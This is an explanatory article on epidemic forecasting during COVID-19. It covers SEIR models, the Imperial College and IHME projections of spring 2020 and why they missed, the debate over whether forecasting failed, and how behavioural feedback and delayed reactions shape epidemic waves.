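# Epidemic forecasting under behavioural feedback during COVID-19

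## How epidemic models work, and how a forecast differs from a projection

Epidemic forecasting estimates how many people an infectious disease will infect, send to hospital or kill over the coming weeks or months. Health officials use the estimates to decide how many hospital beds to prepare and whether to close schools, and newspapers print them. The COVID-19 pandemic was the largest test of epidemic forecasting so far. The first reports of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, came on 31 December 2019. By the end of 2020, the world had 85 million confirmed cases and 1.8 million deaths (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021, *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*).

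Many of the numbers that modellers published during those months ended up far from what happened, partly because the virus was new and the data were poor. Another reason is that people respond to an epidemic. When deaths rise, people stay at home and governments impose closures, which changes the epidemic's course. This loop, in which infections and deaths change behaviour and behaviour changes later infections and deaths, is called behavioural feedback. The standard model is needed first to explain where the loop enters and why it can make a forecast so inaccurate.

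### The SEIR model

A compartmental model sorts a population into a few groups and sets the rates at which people move between them. The SEIR model has four groups. Susceptible people (S) can catch the disease. Exposed people (E) have caught it but cannot yet pass it on. Infectious people (I) can pass it on, and removed people (R) have recovered with immunity or died. With N for the whole population, the equations are these, in the form that *Modeling and Characterizing the Growth of the Texas–New Mexico Measles Outbreak* applies to an outbreak of 2025:

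dS/dt = −β·S·I/N  
dE/dt = β·S·I/N − σ·E  
dI/dt = σ·E − γ·I  
dR/dt = γ·I

Each left-hand side is the change in a group per day. The term β·S·I/N is the number of new infections per day. Each infectious person would infect β others a day if everyone were susceptible, but only a fraction S/N of the population still is, so each infects β·S/N, which falls as S falls. The term is subtracted in the first line and added in the second because newly infected people move from S to E. Exposed people become infectious at the rate σ, so the latent period averages 1/σ days. Infectious people stop being infectious at the rate γ, so they can infect others for an average of 1/γ days.

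This version assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that immunity lasts, and that β never changes. In *Epidemic interventions*, Gog and Hollingsworth (2021) present results from the still simpler SIR model, which has no exposed group. The UK government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) saw an early version of the work in February 2020. Gog and Hollingsworth grant that some of the model's assumptions are plainly wrong for COVID-19, but they defend it as a benchmark for checking more elaborate ones.

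Multiplying infections per day by days of infectiousness gives the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ. It is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody has changed behaviour. The effective reproduction number, Rt, is the average number of people one case infects at time t, given the immunity and the behaviour of that time. In the model, Rt is the current value of β/γ multiplied by S/N. Cases grow while Rt is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. (The R of the removed group is a different quantity that happens to share the letter.)

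### An epidemic with an R0 of 2.4

Report 9, Imperial College London's projections of March 2020, used R0 values from 2 to 2.6. With an R0 of 2.4, each case at the start infects 2.4 others on average. As people recover and become immune, each case has fewer contacts who can still be infected. Once only 1/2.4 of the population, or 42%, is still susceptible, each case infects one other person on average, and new infections stop increasing. The other 58% is the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0.

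It is tempting to conclude that 58% of people catch the disease and the rest escape. The model gives a much worse answer. Let A be the fraction of the population that catches the disease at any time during the epidemic. Each of those people makes, on average, R0 contacts that would infect a susceptible person, so an average member of the population is on the receiving end of R0·A of them. If these contacts fall at random, the chance of avoiding every one is exp(−R0·A). The people who avoid every one are the people who never catch the disease, which gives the final-size equation:

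A = 1 − exp(−R0·A)

The equation cannot be solved for A with ordinary algebra, but trial and error works. Putting 0.88 into the right-hand side gives 1 − exp(−2.11), or 0.879, so the solution is about 88%.

The gap between 58% and 88% is the overshoot, and it arises because the number of people infected is at its highest when growth stops. Gog and Hollingsworth give the share of the population infected at the peak as 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, which is about 22% for an R0 of 2.4. Those people infect nearly one other person each at first, then fewer as the number of susceptible people falls. Another 30% of the population catches the disease while the epidemic shrinks. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model*, proved that the overshoot in the simple model can never exceed 29.8% of the population. It reaches this maximum at an R0 of about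 2.15, so the original strain of COVID-19 was close to having the largest possible overshoot.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the model with the first wave in Manaus, Brazil, a city with few control measures. They estimated an R0 of about 2.3 from the early spread, which implies an overshoot of roughly 29%, and antibody surveys gave 30%. But the model fits less well than this agreement suggests. In the same data, growth stopped when about 36% of the city had been infected, compared with the 57% threshold implied by an R0 of 2.3, and the final share infected was about two thirds, compared with the 86% that the equation gives. If the population mixed uniformly, something other than immunity must have cut transmission by about a third for Rt to reach 1 that early; people may have been meeting less. Alternatively, mixing may have been uneven, so that the people with the most contacts caught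 the virus first and their immunity reduced transmission more.

To calculate deaths from infections, a model also needs the infection fatality rate (IFR), the probability that an infected person dies of the disease. The IFR varies greatly with age. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) estimates that before vaccines it ranged from 0.0023% at age 7 to about 1% at age 60 and 20% at age 90. The median across countries fell from 0.47% in April 2020 to 0.31% at the start of 2021. If 88% of people in a city of a million are infected, the 880,000 infections lead to 4,400 deaths at an IFR of 0.5% and 8,800 at an IFR of 1%. An error in the IFR changes the estimated deaths by the same proportion, and that proportion doesn't grow over time.

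### The part of the model that people choose

The transmission rate β is the number of contacts a person has per day multiplied by the chance that a contact between an infectious and a susceptible person passes on the infection, so it is not a property of the virus alone. *Sensitivity analysis of the infection transmissibility in the UK* expresses R0 as the chance of infection per contact times the contacts per day times the days of infectiousness. With illustrative round numbers of a 4% chance per contact, 12 contacts a day and 5 infectious days, R0 is 0.04 × 12 × 5 = 2.4.

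The chance of transmission per contact is largely biological, although masks and open windows lower it. People, or the governments that instruct them, decide the number of contacts, so an epidemic is only partly a physical system. If everyone in the example goes from 12 contacts a day to 5, a cut of 58%, the reproduction number falls from 2.4 to 1 even if no one is immune. That cut lowers the reproduction number as much as 58% immunity would, but contacts can return within a day, whereas immunity in this model is permanent.

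Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues (2020) measured such a change in *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19*. Just after the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 began, they asked 1,356 UK adults whom they had met the day before. The average was 2.8 contacts, compared with 10.8 in a survey from before the pandemic. Allowing for which age groups meet which, they calculated that this change would reduce a reproduction number of 2.6 to 0.62. They held the chance of infection per contact and the length of infectiousness fixed, so the calculated fall came entirely from changes in contacts. The survey relied on self-reports, and the researchers had to fill in children's contacts from the older data, but a fall of about three quarters is far larger than any plausible error from these sources.

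Variation in contacts also explains much of why a few infected people infect so many others. *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Quilty, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) combined viral load data with UK contact surveys and found that this variation mattered more than differences in how much virus people shed. Before the pandemic, 13.7% of respondents reported more than 20 contacts in a day, compared with 0.4% in the first lockdown.

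In *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) point out that R0 changes with anything that alters how often people meet, from population density to social organisation. They cite a review that found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3. An R0 estimated in Wuhan in January 2020 therefore already reflected the habits of people there.

A non-pharmaceutical intervention (NPI) is any measure other than drugs or vaccines that reduces transmission. Closing schools and banning gatherings reduce contacts, and wearing masks reduces the chance of transmission per contact. Gog and Hollingsworth represent an NPI as a percentage cut in R0 that starts at once and stays in force. In their equations, a 30% cut at the start of the example epidemic lowers the peak from 22% of the population to about 10%, and the total infected from 88% to 68%. A moderate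 measure therefore reduces the peak load on hospitals by a much larger proportion than it reduces total infections. But the modeller has to supply the 30%, because the four equations don't make contacts fall when deaths rise unless someone adds a formula for it (a response function).

### Why small errors grow

While nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially, in proportion to exp(r·t), where r is the daily growth rate and t is the number of days. If a forecaster's estimate of r is off by a small amount d, the forecast is off by a factor of exp(d·t), which also grows exponentially.

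In the example, if each person has one contact fewer per day than assumed, which no one would notice, the forecast is more than three times too high within a month. Leaving out the exposed stage, the growth rate is γ·(R0 − 1), which is 0.28 a day for an R0 of 2.4 and five infectious days. At that rate, ten infectious people become about 44,000 after thirty days. If everyone has 11 contacts a day instead of the assumed 12, R0 is 2.2, the growth rate is 0.24 a day, and ten infectious people become about 13,000.

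Small differences in the reproduction number matter even more when it is close to the threshold of 1. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, compare two strains of a pathogen with reproduction numbers of 1.1 and 1.2 and an infectious period of one day. The second strain's reproduction number is only 9% higher, but its growth rate is double. In 30 days, the slower strain grows 20-fold and the faster one about 400-fold.

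In March 2020 the error was large. The UK Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, warned on 16 March that without drastic action cases could double every 5 or 6 days. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in European countries had been doubling about every 3 days before strong measures began. Over three weeks, doubling every 6 days multiplies cases by 11, and doubling every 3 days multiplies them by 128. They also found that a new measure typically took at least 9 days to affect the case counts, long enough for another eightfold rise. A better estimate of R0 would not have shown how fast cases were growing, because a growth rate of 0.25 a day was consistent with values of R0 from 2 to 5, depending on assumptions about when people become infectious.

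### Forecast, projection, scenario

A projection states what would happen if stated assumptions held. Suppose a bank's app shows a customer this message on the first of the month: "If you keep spending £50 a day, your account will be empty on the 20th." The message is a projection, and its assumption, spending £50 a day, is the scenario. If the customer spends less and still has money on the 20th, the projection was not wrong, because its assumption was not met.

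A forecast is a statement of what will happen that accounts for uncertainty about future behaviour. To make one, the bank would have to judge how likely the customer is to cut back. Suppose it puts the chance of unchanged spending at 30%, in which case the account will certainly be empty, and gives a customer who cuts back a 5% chance of running out. The forecast is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about a 34% chance that the account will be empty. If the account still has money in it on the 20th, that counts slightly against the forecast, and a long run of such forecasts would show whether the bank's percentages are accurate.

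Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*. They note that forecasts and projections both rest on assumptions, but a forecaster combines the uncertainty about those assumptions into a single set of probabilities, while someone making projections keeps a few assumptions separate and usually does not estimate how likely they are. They add that a set of scenarios can become a forecast if it covers the important uncertainties and someone assigns a probability to each scenario, as the bank did. Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London used the terms differently at a workshop reported in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. He reserved "projection" for an extrapolation of current conditions and "scenario" for an extrapolation under changed ones, and complained that people call all of these "forecasts".

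The customer may also read the bank's forecast and change their behaviour in response. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because nothing people do in response to a weather forecast measurably affects the weather, as Record and Pershing (2020) observe in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*. A prediction is reflexive if publishing it helps to bring about or prevent what it predicts. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) use the older terms "self-fulfilling" for a prediction that helps to cause the event and "self-defeating" for one that helps to prevent it.

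## The projections of spring 2020 and what became of them

Two models published ten days apart supplied many of the numbers that newspapers printed in spring 2020. On 16 March, a team at Imperial College London projected 2.2 million deaths in the United States if neither governments nor individuals did anything about the virus. The team did not mean this number as a forecast. On 26 March, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington forecast 81,114 US deaths over the next four months, about half of the roughly 155,000 recorded by early August 2020. By March 2022, the country had recorded just under a million deaths.

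### How CovidSim works

The SEIR model reduces a population to four totals. CovidSim, the program behind the Imperial projections, is an individual-based model, which means that it keeps a separate record for every simulated person. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, adapted it from a program for planning against pandemic influenza. That program was one of three that US-funded groups used in the 2000s to study how to contain a flu outbreak, according to Eubank, Eckstrand and colleagues (2020), in their *Commentary on Ferguson, et al.*

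Each run starts by building an artificial population, with people placed in households according to census data and assigned to schools and to workplaces at realistic commuting distances. An infectious person can infect others at home, at school or work, or in the wider community, where the risk falls with distance. About a third of transmission happens in each setting. Ferguson and colleagues started the epidemic in early January 2020 with infections that doubled every five days, and adjusted the number of these infections until simulated deaths matched those recorded by 14 March. They set R0 at 2.4, based on the early growth of cases in Wuhan.

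Each infected person's course of illness depends on age. Across all ages, 4.4% of infected people go to hospital, 30% of hospital patients need intensive care, and half of those in intensive care die. The infection fatality ratio is 0.9% overall, ranging from 0.002% in children under 10 to 9.3% in people aged 80 or over.

CovidSim projected that, with no measures and no change in behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus and 510,000 people would die in Great Britain (the UK without Northern Ireland). The final-size equation gives 88% infected for the same R0. Much of the difference probably arises because infectious people in CovidSim keep meeting the same people at home and at school, many of whom have already had the virus. Eubank and colleagues expected the model's general conclusions to resemble those of a simple compartmental model, since it still simplifies social life.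 The extra detail is more useful for comparing measures such as school closures, because the four SEIR equations do not represent schools.

The estimate of 510,000 deaths is less precise than it looks. Ferguson and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4% for the infection fatality rate (IFR), and that range alone implies a total between about 230,000 and 790,000. Varying R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 had a smaller effect, giving 410,000 to 550,000 deaths.

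### From no measures to suppression

To simulate an NPI, the team changed contact rates by fixed percentages. Under case isolation, 70% of people with symptoms stay home for a week and cut their contacts outside the household by 75%. Under household quarantine, half of the affected households stay home for 14 days, during which contacts within the household double. General social distancing cuts contacts in the community by 75% and at work by 25%, and raises contacts at home by 25%.

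Ferguson and colleagues combined these measures into two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic but leaves Rt above 1 until enough people are immune. Suppression pushes Rt below 1 and must keep it there, at least intermittently, until a vaccine arrives. The table gives their results for an R0 of 2.4, with measures triggered at 100 intensive-care cases. The suppression runs cover two years. British authorities recorded about 160,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test in the two years from March 2020. Counts from death certificates are somewhat higher.

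| Scenario for Great Britain | Deaths | Ratio to recorded deaths | Peak intensive-care beds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures, no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 3.2 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation for three months: case isolation, household quarantine, distancing of over-70s | 258,000 | 1.6 | 61,000 |
| Suppression: case isolation, household quarantine, general distancing | 87,000 | 0.5 | 11,000 |
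| Suppression: case isolation, general distancing, school and university closure | 19,000 | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Suppression: all four measures | 13,000 | 0.1 | 1,800 |

Great Britain could provide about 5,000 intensive-care beds in an emergency, so only the last two scenarios stay within capacity. That was the team's main argument for suppression. They had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days, after data from Italy and the UK doubled the estimate of how many patients would need intensive care.

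Britain's recorded death toll falls between the projections for mitigation and suppression, but it does not test either, because Britain followed neither schedule. The government imposed a national lockdown on 23 March, relaxed it over the summer and tightened restrictions again as cases rose. Vaccination began in December 2020, and more transmissible variants spread. A fair test would require running the model with the measures Britain actually took, as researchers later did. For the United States, the team projected 1.1 to 1.2 million deaths under mitigation. The recorded toll came close to that by coincidence, since the country never adopted the three-month programme.

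Adding school and university closure to the package in the table raised projected deaths from 258,000 to 363,000. With schools shut, fewer people catch the virus during the three months, so more are still susceptible when the measures end, and a second wave follows. By then, people over 70 have stopped distancing or soon will. This result depends on the assumption that everyone returns to normal contacts on schedule and keeps them up while a large second wave kills people around them.

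In the suppression scenarios of Ferguson and colleagues, the government starts general distancing and school closure when weekly intensive-care cases cross a threshold, and stops them when cases fall to a quarter of that threshold. The simulated epidemic returns in repeated waves, and with all four measures in use, distancing is in force 77% of the time. This is a simple form of behavioural feedback, but it applies only to official orders. Eubank and colleagues pointed out that the model also assumes no delay between a rise in intensive-care cases and the government's response.

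### A death curve that had to come down

IHME avoided assumptions about contacts by modelling deaths directly. Its forecasting team described the April version in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). For each place, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the cumulative death rate:

D(t) = (p/2) · [1 + erf(α·(t − β))]

Here erf is the Gaussian error function, which climbs from −1 to 1. The parameter p is the final death rate, β is the day on which daily deaths peak, and α sets how steeply they rise. The slope of D(t) gives the daily deaths:

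(p·α/√π) · exp(−α²·(t − β)²)

This is the symmetrical bell curve of the normal distribution, so deaths have to fall as fast as they rose. Suppose a state has 100 deaths a day three weeks before the peak and 1,000 at the peak. Three weeks after the peak, the curve is back at 100 a day, and after six weeks it is down to one death every ten days.

The formula has no terms for infection, immunity or contacts. IHME accounted for social distancing through β, which depended on how soon a place imposed restrictions after deaths passed 0.31 per million people. To estimate that relationship, the team needed places where deaths had already peaked, and at the end of March the only one was Wuhan. IHME's update of 5 April 2020 added seven regions of Italy and Spain, and the April paper used 13 places in China, Italy, Spain and the United States. All of them had imposed strict distancing. IHME therefore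 modelled the future peak and decline of deaths in a US state where they were still rising on places that had locked down, whether or not the state's residents would stay at home as long.

For places with at least 18 days of data, the April version added 13 bell curves spaced two days apart. The sum could have a broad, flat top, but it still fell steeply after the last curve peaked. Because the team assumed that distancing would continue and left out any resurgence, their "forecast" was a projection by the definitions used here.

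The totals changed often. Most of those below come from IHME's own papers and updates. Manchester Ink Link, a local news site in New Hampshire, reprinted the 2 April update, and a University of Washington page carried CNN's report of the 8 April figure. The 27 April total comes from KFF Health News' *Popular model adjusts forecast to 74K U.S. deaths by August*, and the 29 April total comes from The Jakarta Post's *Virus model sees near doubling of US deaths* (2020).

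| Date in 2020 | Projected US deaths by early August | 95% interval, where available |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 |
| 2 April | 93,531 | – |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431–136,401 |
| 8 April | 60,415 | – |
| 13 April | 68,841 | – |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 |
| 27 April | about 74,000 | 56,563–130,666 |
| 29 April | 72,433 | – |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 |
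| 10 May | 137,184 | 102,783–223,489 |

The first interval was wide enough to include the roughly 155,000 deaths that followed. The three April intervals in the table all missed that figure, although IHME had more data by then. CIDRAP's *CDC: US COVID-19 death toll likely higher than reported* gave a count of 60,316 at the end of April, less than two weeks after IHME's central estimate had put deaths by August at 60,308. That count was probably too low, because total deaths in seven hard-hit states had run almost 50% above normal.

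On 4 May 2020, IHME joined the curve to a model of disease transmission, and the projected total nearly doubled. IHME's announcement attributed the rise to growing mobility and to the easing of restrictions expected in 31 states by 11 May. Because the method changed on the same day, the announcement does not show how much of the rise came from behaviour. The European totals suggest that reopening in the US was not the whole explanation. The UK projection rose by half, from 27,100 to 40,555, even though IHME had not yet applied the new model to Europe.

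### Three kinds of error

A published number can turn out wrong because readers ignore the condition it depends on, because the modeller leaves out behaviour or assumes it stays fixed, or because the data or method is faulty. Only the second and third are modelling errors.

The Imperial totals of 510,000 and 2.2 million deaths assumed an "(unlikely) absence" of control measures and spontaneous changes in behaviour, but readers left out this condition. Ferguson and colleagues had called such changes highly likely even without government orders. *Revisiting March 2020*, an essay on an economics blog, observes that critics attacked the totals as naive predictions, although most of the report concerns ways to avoid them. The essay quotes the epidemiologist Eleanor Murray, who described the numbers as a rapid estimate of the worst case. It adds that many of the same critics accepted the bell shape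 of the unmitigated curve and expected the epidemic to end by summer. That curve describes an uncontrolled epidemic. In the report's simulations of repeated restrictions, waves lasted through 2021.

*COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* also misstates the timing, placing the projected 510,000 and 2.2 million deaths "by mid-April" without suppression. In Report 9, intensive-care beds run out in April, and daily deaths peak after about three months.

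Both models were flawed in treating behaviour as fixed. Pawson (2020), in *The coronavirus response*, objected that Ferguson and colleagues treated compliance as a fixed response to a stimulus, when real people comply, resist, learn and grow weary. This is a fair criticism of the mitigation and suppression results, which depend on assumed percentages such as 70% compliance with case isolation. It is a weaker criticism of the worst-case projection, which deliberately left behaviour unchanged.

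Errors about behaviour made IHME's projected death toll first too high and then too low. On 17 April, IHME cut the total to 60,308, partly because mobile phone data showed that people in some states, especially in the South, had reduced their movements earlier than the model predicted. The model also left out any resurgence. Its curve could only fall, so its total was bound to be too low once people began to move about again.

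The slow decline in deaths after the April peak exposed a flaw in IHME's method. IHME's late April update, quoted in GeekWire's *Coronavirus modelers raise projected U.S. death toll*, reported flatter peaks in many states and deaths that were "not falling very quickly after the peak". Johns Hopkins' review of *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths* had noted that the model's statistical approach limited its ability to capture slow declines and resurgences. People's behaviour may explain why deaths fell slowly, but a less rigid curve could have matched the decline.

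Next-day forecasts most clearly separate errors caused by data and method from those caused by changes in behaviour. By the delays the two teams used, a person who dies of COVID-19 was infected about 18 days earlier, with five days to symptoms, five more to hospital and another eight to death, so nothing people do today can noticeably change tomorrow's deaths. In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) compared IHME's next-day forecasts for each state with the deaths reported. Reported deaths should fall outside a 95% interval 5% of the time, but between 30 March and 2 April they did so in 51% to 76% of states, depending on the day. Most of the forecasts that missed were too high on 30 March and too low on 31 March.

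Some of this was noise, since states do not report deaths evenly from day to day, but a sound interval would have allowed for it. IHME widened its intervals in April, and on most days after that, the death counts of between 74% and 100% of states fell inside them. But Marchant and colleagues found that the central estimates had not improved. After the revision in early May, the intervals narrowed again, and only 45% of states had death counts inside the next-day interval for 2 May.

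Other models had problems like IHME's. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) tested four models on daily deaths in New York State from 25 March to 5 June. Only 10.2% of their predictions came within 10% of the true number, however far ahead the models were predicting. IHME's forecasts of intensive-care use in the state were highly inaccurate until early May, after the wave had begun to recede.

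Report 9 also contained a data error, which made the danger look less immediate than it was. Its simulations began with a doubling time of five days, whereas Pellis and colleagues estimated about three days for Europe. Correcting this would have changed the projected death toll little, since raising R0 from 2.4 to 2.6 adds only 8% to deaths in the worst case, but it would have shown that there was less time to act. The calculations were reproducible. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provided the files for regenerating the report's tables, and CODECHECK, a scheme in which an outsider reruns published code, certified them. Such a rerun checks the calculations but not the assumptions.

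### Had forecasting failed?

*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) argued in June 2020 that the problems went well beyond a few bad models. The 2022 journal version lists a dozen causes. Some concern the inputs, such as poor data and poor evidence on the effects of past interventions. Others concern the models, including wrong assumptions and estimates that swing widely when an input changes slightly. The rest are failings of the modellers and their institutions: a lack of transparency, missing expertise, groupthink and selective reporting. Ioannidis and his colleagues wanted forecasting to continue, and recommended predicting whole distributions instead of single numbers, checking models continually against results, and weighing the harms of lockdowns along with those of the virus.

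The next-day tests support their central point, because those errors cannot have come from people reacting to the epidemic. However, the evidence is narrower than their title, since much of it concerns IHME, and Cripps and Tanner also co-wrote *Learning as We Go*. Their list also involves behaviour more than it first appears to, because a modeller who has poor evidence on the effects of an intervention often does not know how people will respond to it.

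Ioannidis also held that forecasters had been too pessimistic, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020). IHME's totals for April do not fit that description because they were far too low. Report 9's worst case fits it only if readers ignore the condition attached to it.

The best-known reply came from the risk writer Nassim Taleb, with Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo, in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*. *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), which compares the two papers, quotes Taleb as writing, "Both forecasters and their critics are wrong." He objected to basing decisions on a single number, however good the model.

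A variable is fat-tailed if rare extreme values account for much of its average. Suppose the chance that an outbreak kills more than x people is proportional to 1/x. Outbreaks with over 10,000 deaths are then a tenth as common as those with over 1,000, but about ten times as deadly. Each tenfold step in size adds the same amount to the average, so the average depends on the size of the largest possible outbreak, which nobody knows. On this view, a forecast of 60,000 deaths that turns out too low, or one of 2.2 million that turns out too high, is little evidence of whether acting early was right.

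Ioannidis and Taleb drew opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty. Ioannidis wanted more reliable information before governments made decisions that cost billions. Taleb and his co-authors argued that not knowing how bad the epidemic could get was a reason to act. Waiting for data in March 2020 meant letting infections grow, and at a doubling time of three days they multiply by 25 in two weeks. Ioannidis and his co-authors replied that lockdowns could also have extreme consequences, for health as well as the economy. When both acting and waiting carry such risks, governments cannot choose between them just by guarding against the worst case.

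Taleb's objection is also weaker for routine planning, because to staff its wards next week, a hospital needs to estimate how many patients will arrive. IHME first built its model for UW Medicine, the University of Washington's hospital system, which responded to the projections by postponing non-urgent surgery and reorganising its intensive-care beds.

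## How reactions to danger reshape an epidemic

A response function makes β in the SEIR equations fall as perceived danger rises. One of the simplest is

β = β0/(1 + α·f)

Here f is recent daily deaths per million people, β0 is the transmission rate when nobody has changed their behaviour, and α sets how strongly people and governments react. Modellers call behaviour endogenous when the model computes it from its own state, as in this formula, and exogenous when they supply it from data or assumptions, as the Imperial team did with its fixed percentages.

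### Why deaths settle at a level

Suppose people halve their transmission when f reaches 2, which in a country of 67 million means 134 deaths a day. Then 1 + 2α = 2, so α = 0.5. While almost everyone is still susceptible, Rt = R0/(1 + α·f). It equals 1 when 1 + α·f = R0, so growth stops at

f* = (R0 − 1)/α

For an R0 of 2.4, f* is 1.4/0.5, or 2.8 deaths per million per day. For an R0 of 5, it is 8. Roughly doubling R0 nearly triples the death rate because it takes more deaths to frighten people into cutting transmission by 80% than by 58%.

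When deaths are below 2.8 per million per day, people are not cautious enough to stop the epidemic, and deaths rise. Above that rate, caution pushes Rt below 1 and deaths fall. Either way, Rt moves back towards 1. Nobody has to choose this rate, and a society "tolerates" it only in the sense that a lower one does not alarm people enough to stop the growth.

Immunity plays little part in this at first. At an infection fatality rate of 0.5%, 2.8 deaths per million people per day correspond to 560 infections per million per day. If deaths stayed at the balance point for a year, about 17% of the population would catch the virus, and the balance point would fall to about 2.0 as the susceptible share shrank. With a fixed β, the epidemic would keep growing until 58% of the population had caught the virus.

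Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, calculated the balance point for a more general formula in which people can react gradually or abruptly. They divide β by 1 + (f/c)^k, where c is the death rate that halves transmission and k sets how abrupt the reaction is. Deaths then stop rising at c·(R0 − 1)^(1/k). With their values of R0 = 3 and c = 5 deaths per million per day, deaths level off at 10 per million per day when k = 1 and at 5.9 when k = 4. A high k describes people who ignore deaths below c and react strongly above it, which keeps the plateau close to c. Weitz and colleagues were trying to explain the slow decline in deaths that IHME's curve had not predicted.

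Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) report in *A missing behavioural feedback in COVID-19 models* that estimates of Rt up to May 2022 averaged 0.97 across all countries, and that the averages for 140 countries lay between 0.9 and 1.1. They credit behavioural feedback for keeping Rt near 1, but the average is weak evidence of this, because a long-run average has to be near 1 whatever the cause. If successive infections are a week apart, two years contain 104 rounds of infection, and a country whose daily cases ended 10,000 times higher than they began would still have an average Rt of only about 1.09. Stronger evidence is that growth kept stopping while most people were still susceptible.

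The tendency of Rt to move towards 1 also explains why a very crude forecast did well. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (2022), the same three researchers compared 61 models of US deaths with the rule that future deaths will equal the last observed number, and the rule beat many of the models. An Rt of 1 produces steady deaths, so the rule is right whenever people's reactions keep Rt near 1. A modeller who measures an Rt of 1.2 and assumes it will last for eight weeks, with six days between successive infections, forecasts a more than fivefold rise, most of which people's reactions would probably prevent.

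### How delay produces waves

So far, we have assumed that people react to infections immediately. But people who watch the death count react late, because deaths follow infections by about 18 days.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each infected person infects others six days later, so 18 days are three rounds of infection. Let x be the number of deaths per million per day that a round of infections will eventually cause. Then, with the R0 of 2.4 and the α of 0.5 used above,

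x(next round) = x(this round) · 2.4/(1 + 0.5·x(three rounds ago))

When x starts at 0.01, by the time deaths pass 2.8 per million per day, people have caught infections that will kill about 18 per million per day, more than six times the balance point. As those deaths occur, people cut their contacts so sharply that infections almost vanish. Deaths then fall, people return to normal, and a second peak of about 18 follows 90 days after the first. The calculation leaves out immunity, but at a fatality rate of 0.5%, a wave infects less than 9% of the population, too few for immunity to end it.

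Without the delay, deaths rise smoothly to 2.8 and stay there. With a 12-day delay, they come in shrinking waves, the first two peaking at 7.9 and 5.9. Weitz and colleagues likewise found that the waves grew larger as they lengthened the hospital stay before death from 7 to 28 days. Real reactions lag less than those in this calculation, because people also follow case counts, hospital reports and news from other places, which can warn them before local deaths rise.

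Countries had between three and seven COVID-19 peaks by mid-2022, usually a few months apart. Rahmandad and colleagues argue that causes other than delayed reactions to danger cannot account for all of them. The peaks did not follow the seasons, their spacing varied more between countries than fading immunity would suggest, and many came without a new dominant variant. The researchers claim only that delayed reactions could be one cause among several.

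People may also take up precautions faster than they drop them. The SEIRb model in *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (the b stands for behaviour) therefore has separate delays for rising and falling danger. If people react quickly when danger rises, fewer infections build up before they take precautions, which lowers the peak. A long delay when danger falls postpones the next wave. Suppose perceived danger is 8 deaths per million per day when deaths suddenly stop, and then fades exponentially. With a time constant of 10 days, it takes about 10 days to fall to 2.8, which is low enough for infections to start growing again. With a time constant of 60 days, it takes about 63 days. Infections keep falling during that time, so the next wave also starts from a smaller number.

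Weitz and colleagues found in mobility data for 17 US states that, in most of them, people began moving about more before deaths had peaked, rather than relaxing slowly. In a model driven only by deaths, people are most cautious at the peak. Adding fatigue to the model reproduced the early rise in movement. To get a single peak as well, they had to assume that people kept some habits that made each contact safer, such as wearing masks. Rypdal, Bianchi and Rypdal (2020) made a stronger claim in the title of their paper, *Intervention Fatigue is the Primary Cause of Strong Secondary Waves*. If the reaction weakens over time, α is not constant and the balance point rises.

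### When waves grow instead of shrinking

A response function describes how much people react but gives no reason for it. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, derive the reaction from incentives. A fraction x of the population keeps its distance, and β = β0·(1 − x). The fraction changes according to the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

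dx/dt = x·(1 − x)·(payoff of caution − payoff of carelessness)

The behaviour with the higher payoff spreads, and it spreads fastest when the population is evenly split. The payoffs depend on how many people are infectious and on what everyone else is doing. Caution never has the higher payoff when nobody is infectious.

The shape of the epidemic depends on whether a cautious person among careless people gains from caution when danger is high. If not, caution does not spread, and the epidemic has one large peak. If so, infections come in waves with lower peaks.

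Whether the waves shrink or grow depends on how other people's caution changes the incentive to be cautious. In one case simulated by Hong and colleagues, caution is worthwhile once 1% of the population is infectious if others are careless, but only above 3.6% if others are cautious. Some people therefore start early, and some stop as soon as others are protecting them, which keeps the swings small. In another case, the thresholds are 1.67% when others are careless and 1.25% when they are cautious. People wait for others to start, and once caution is common they keep it up at lower infection levels. This works like a delay, so the waves grow at first. They cannot keep growing because each one leaves more people immune and the model has no reinfection.

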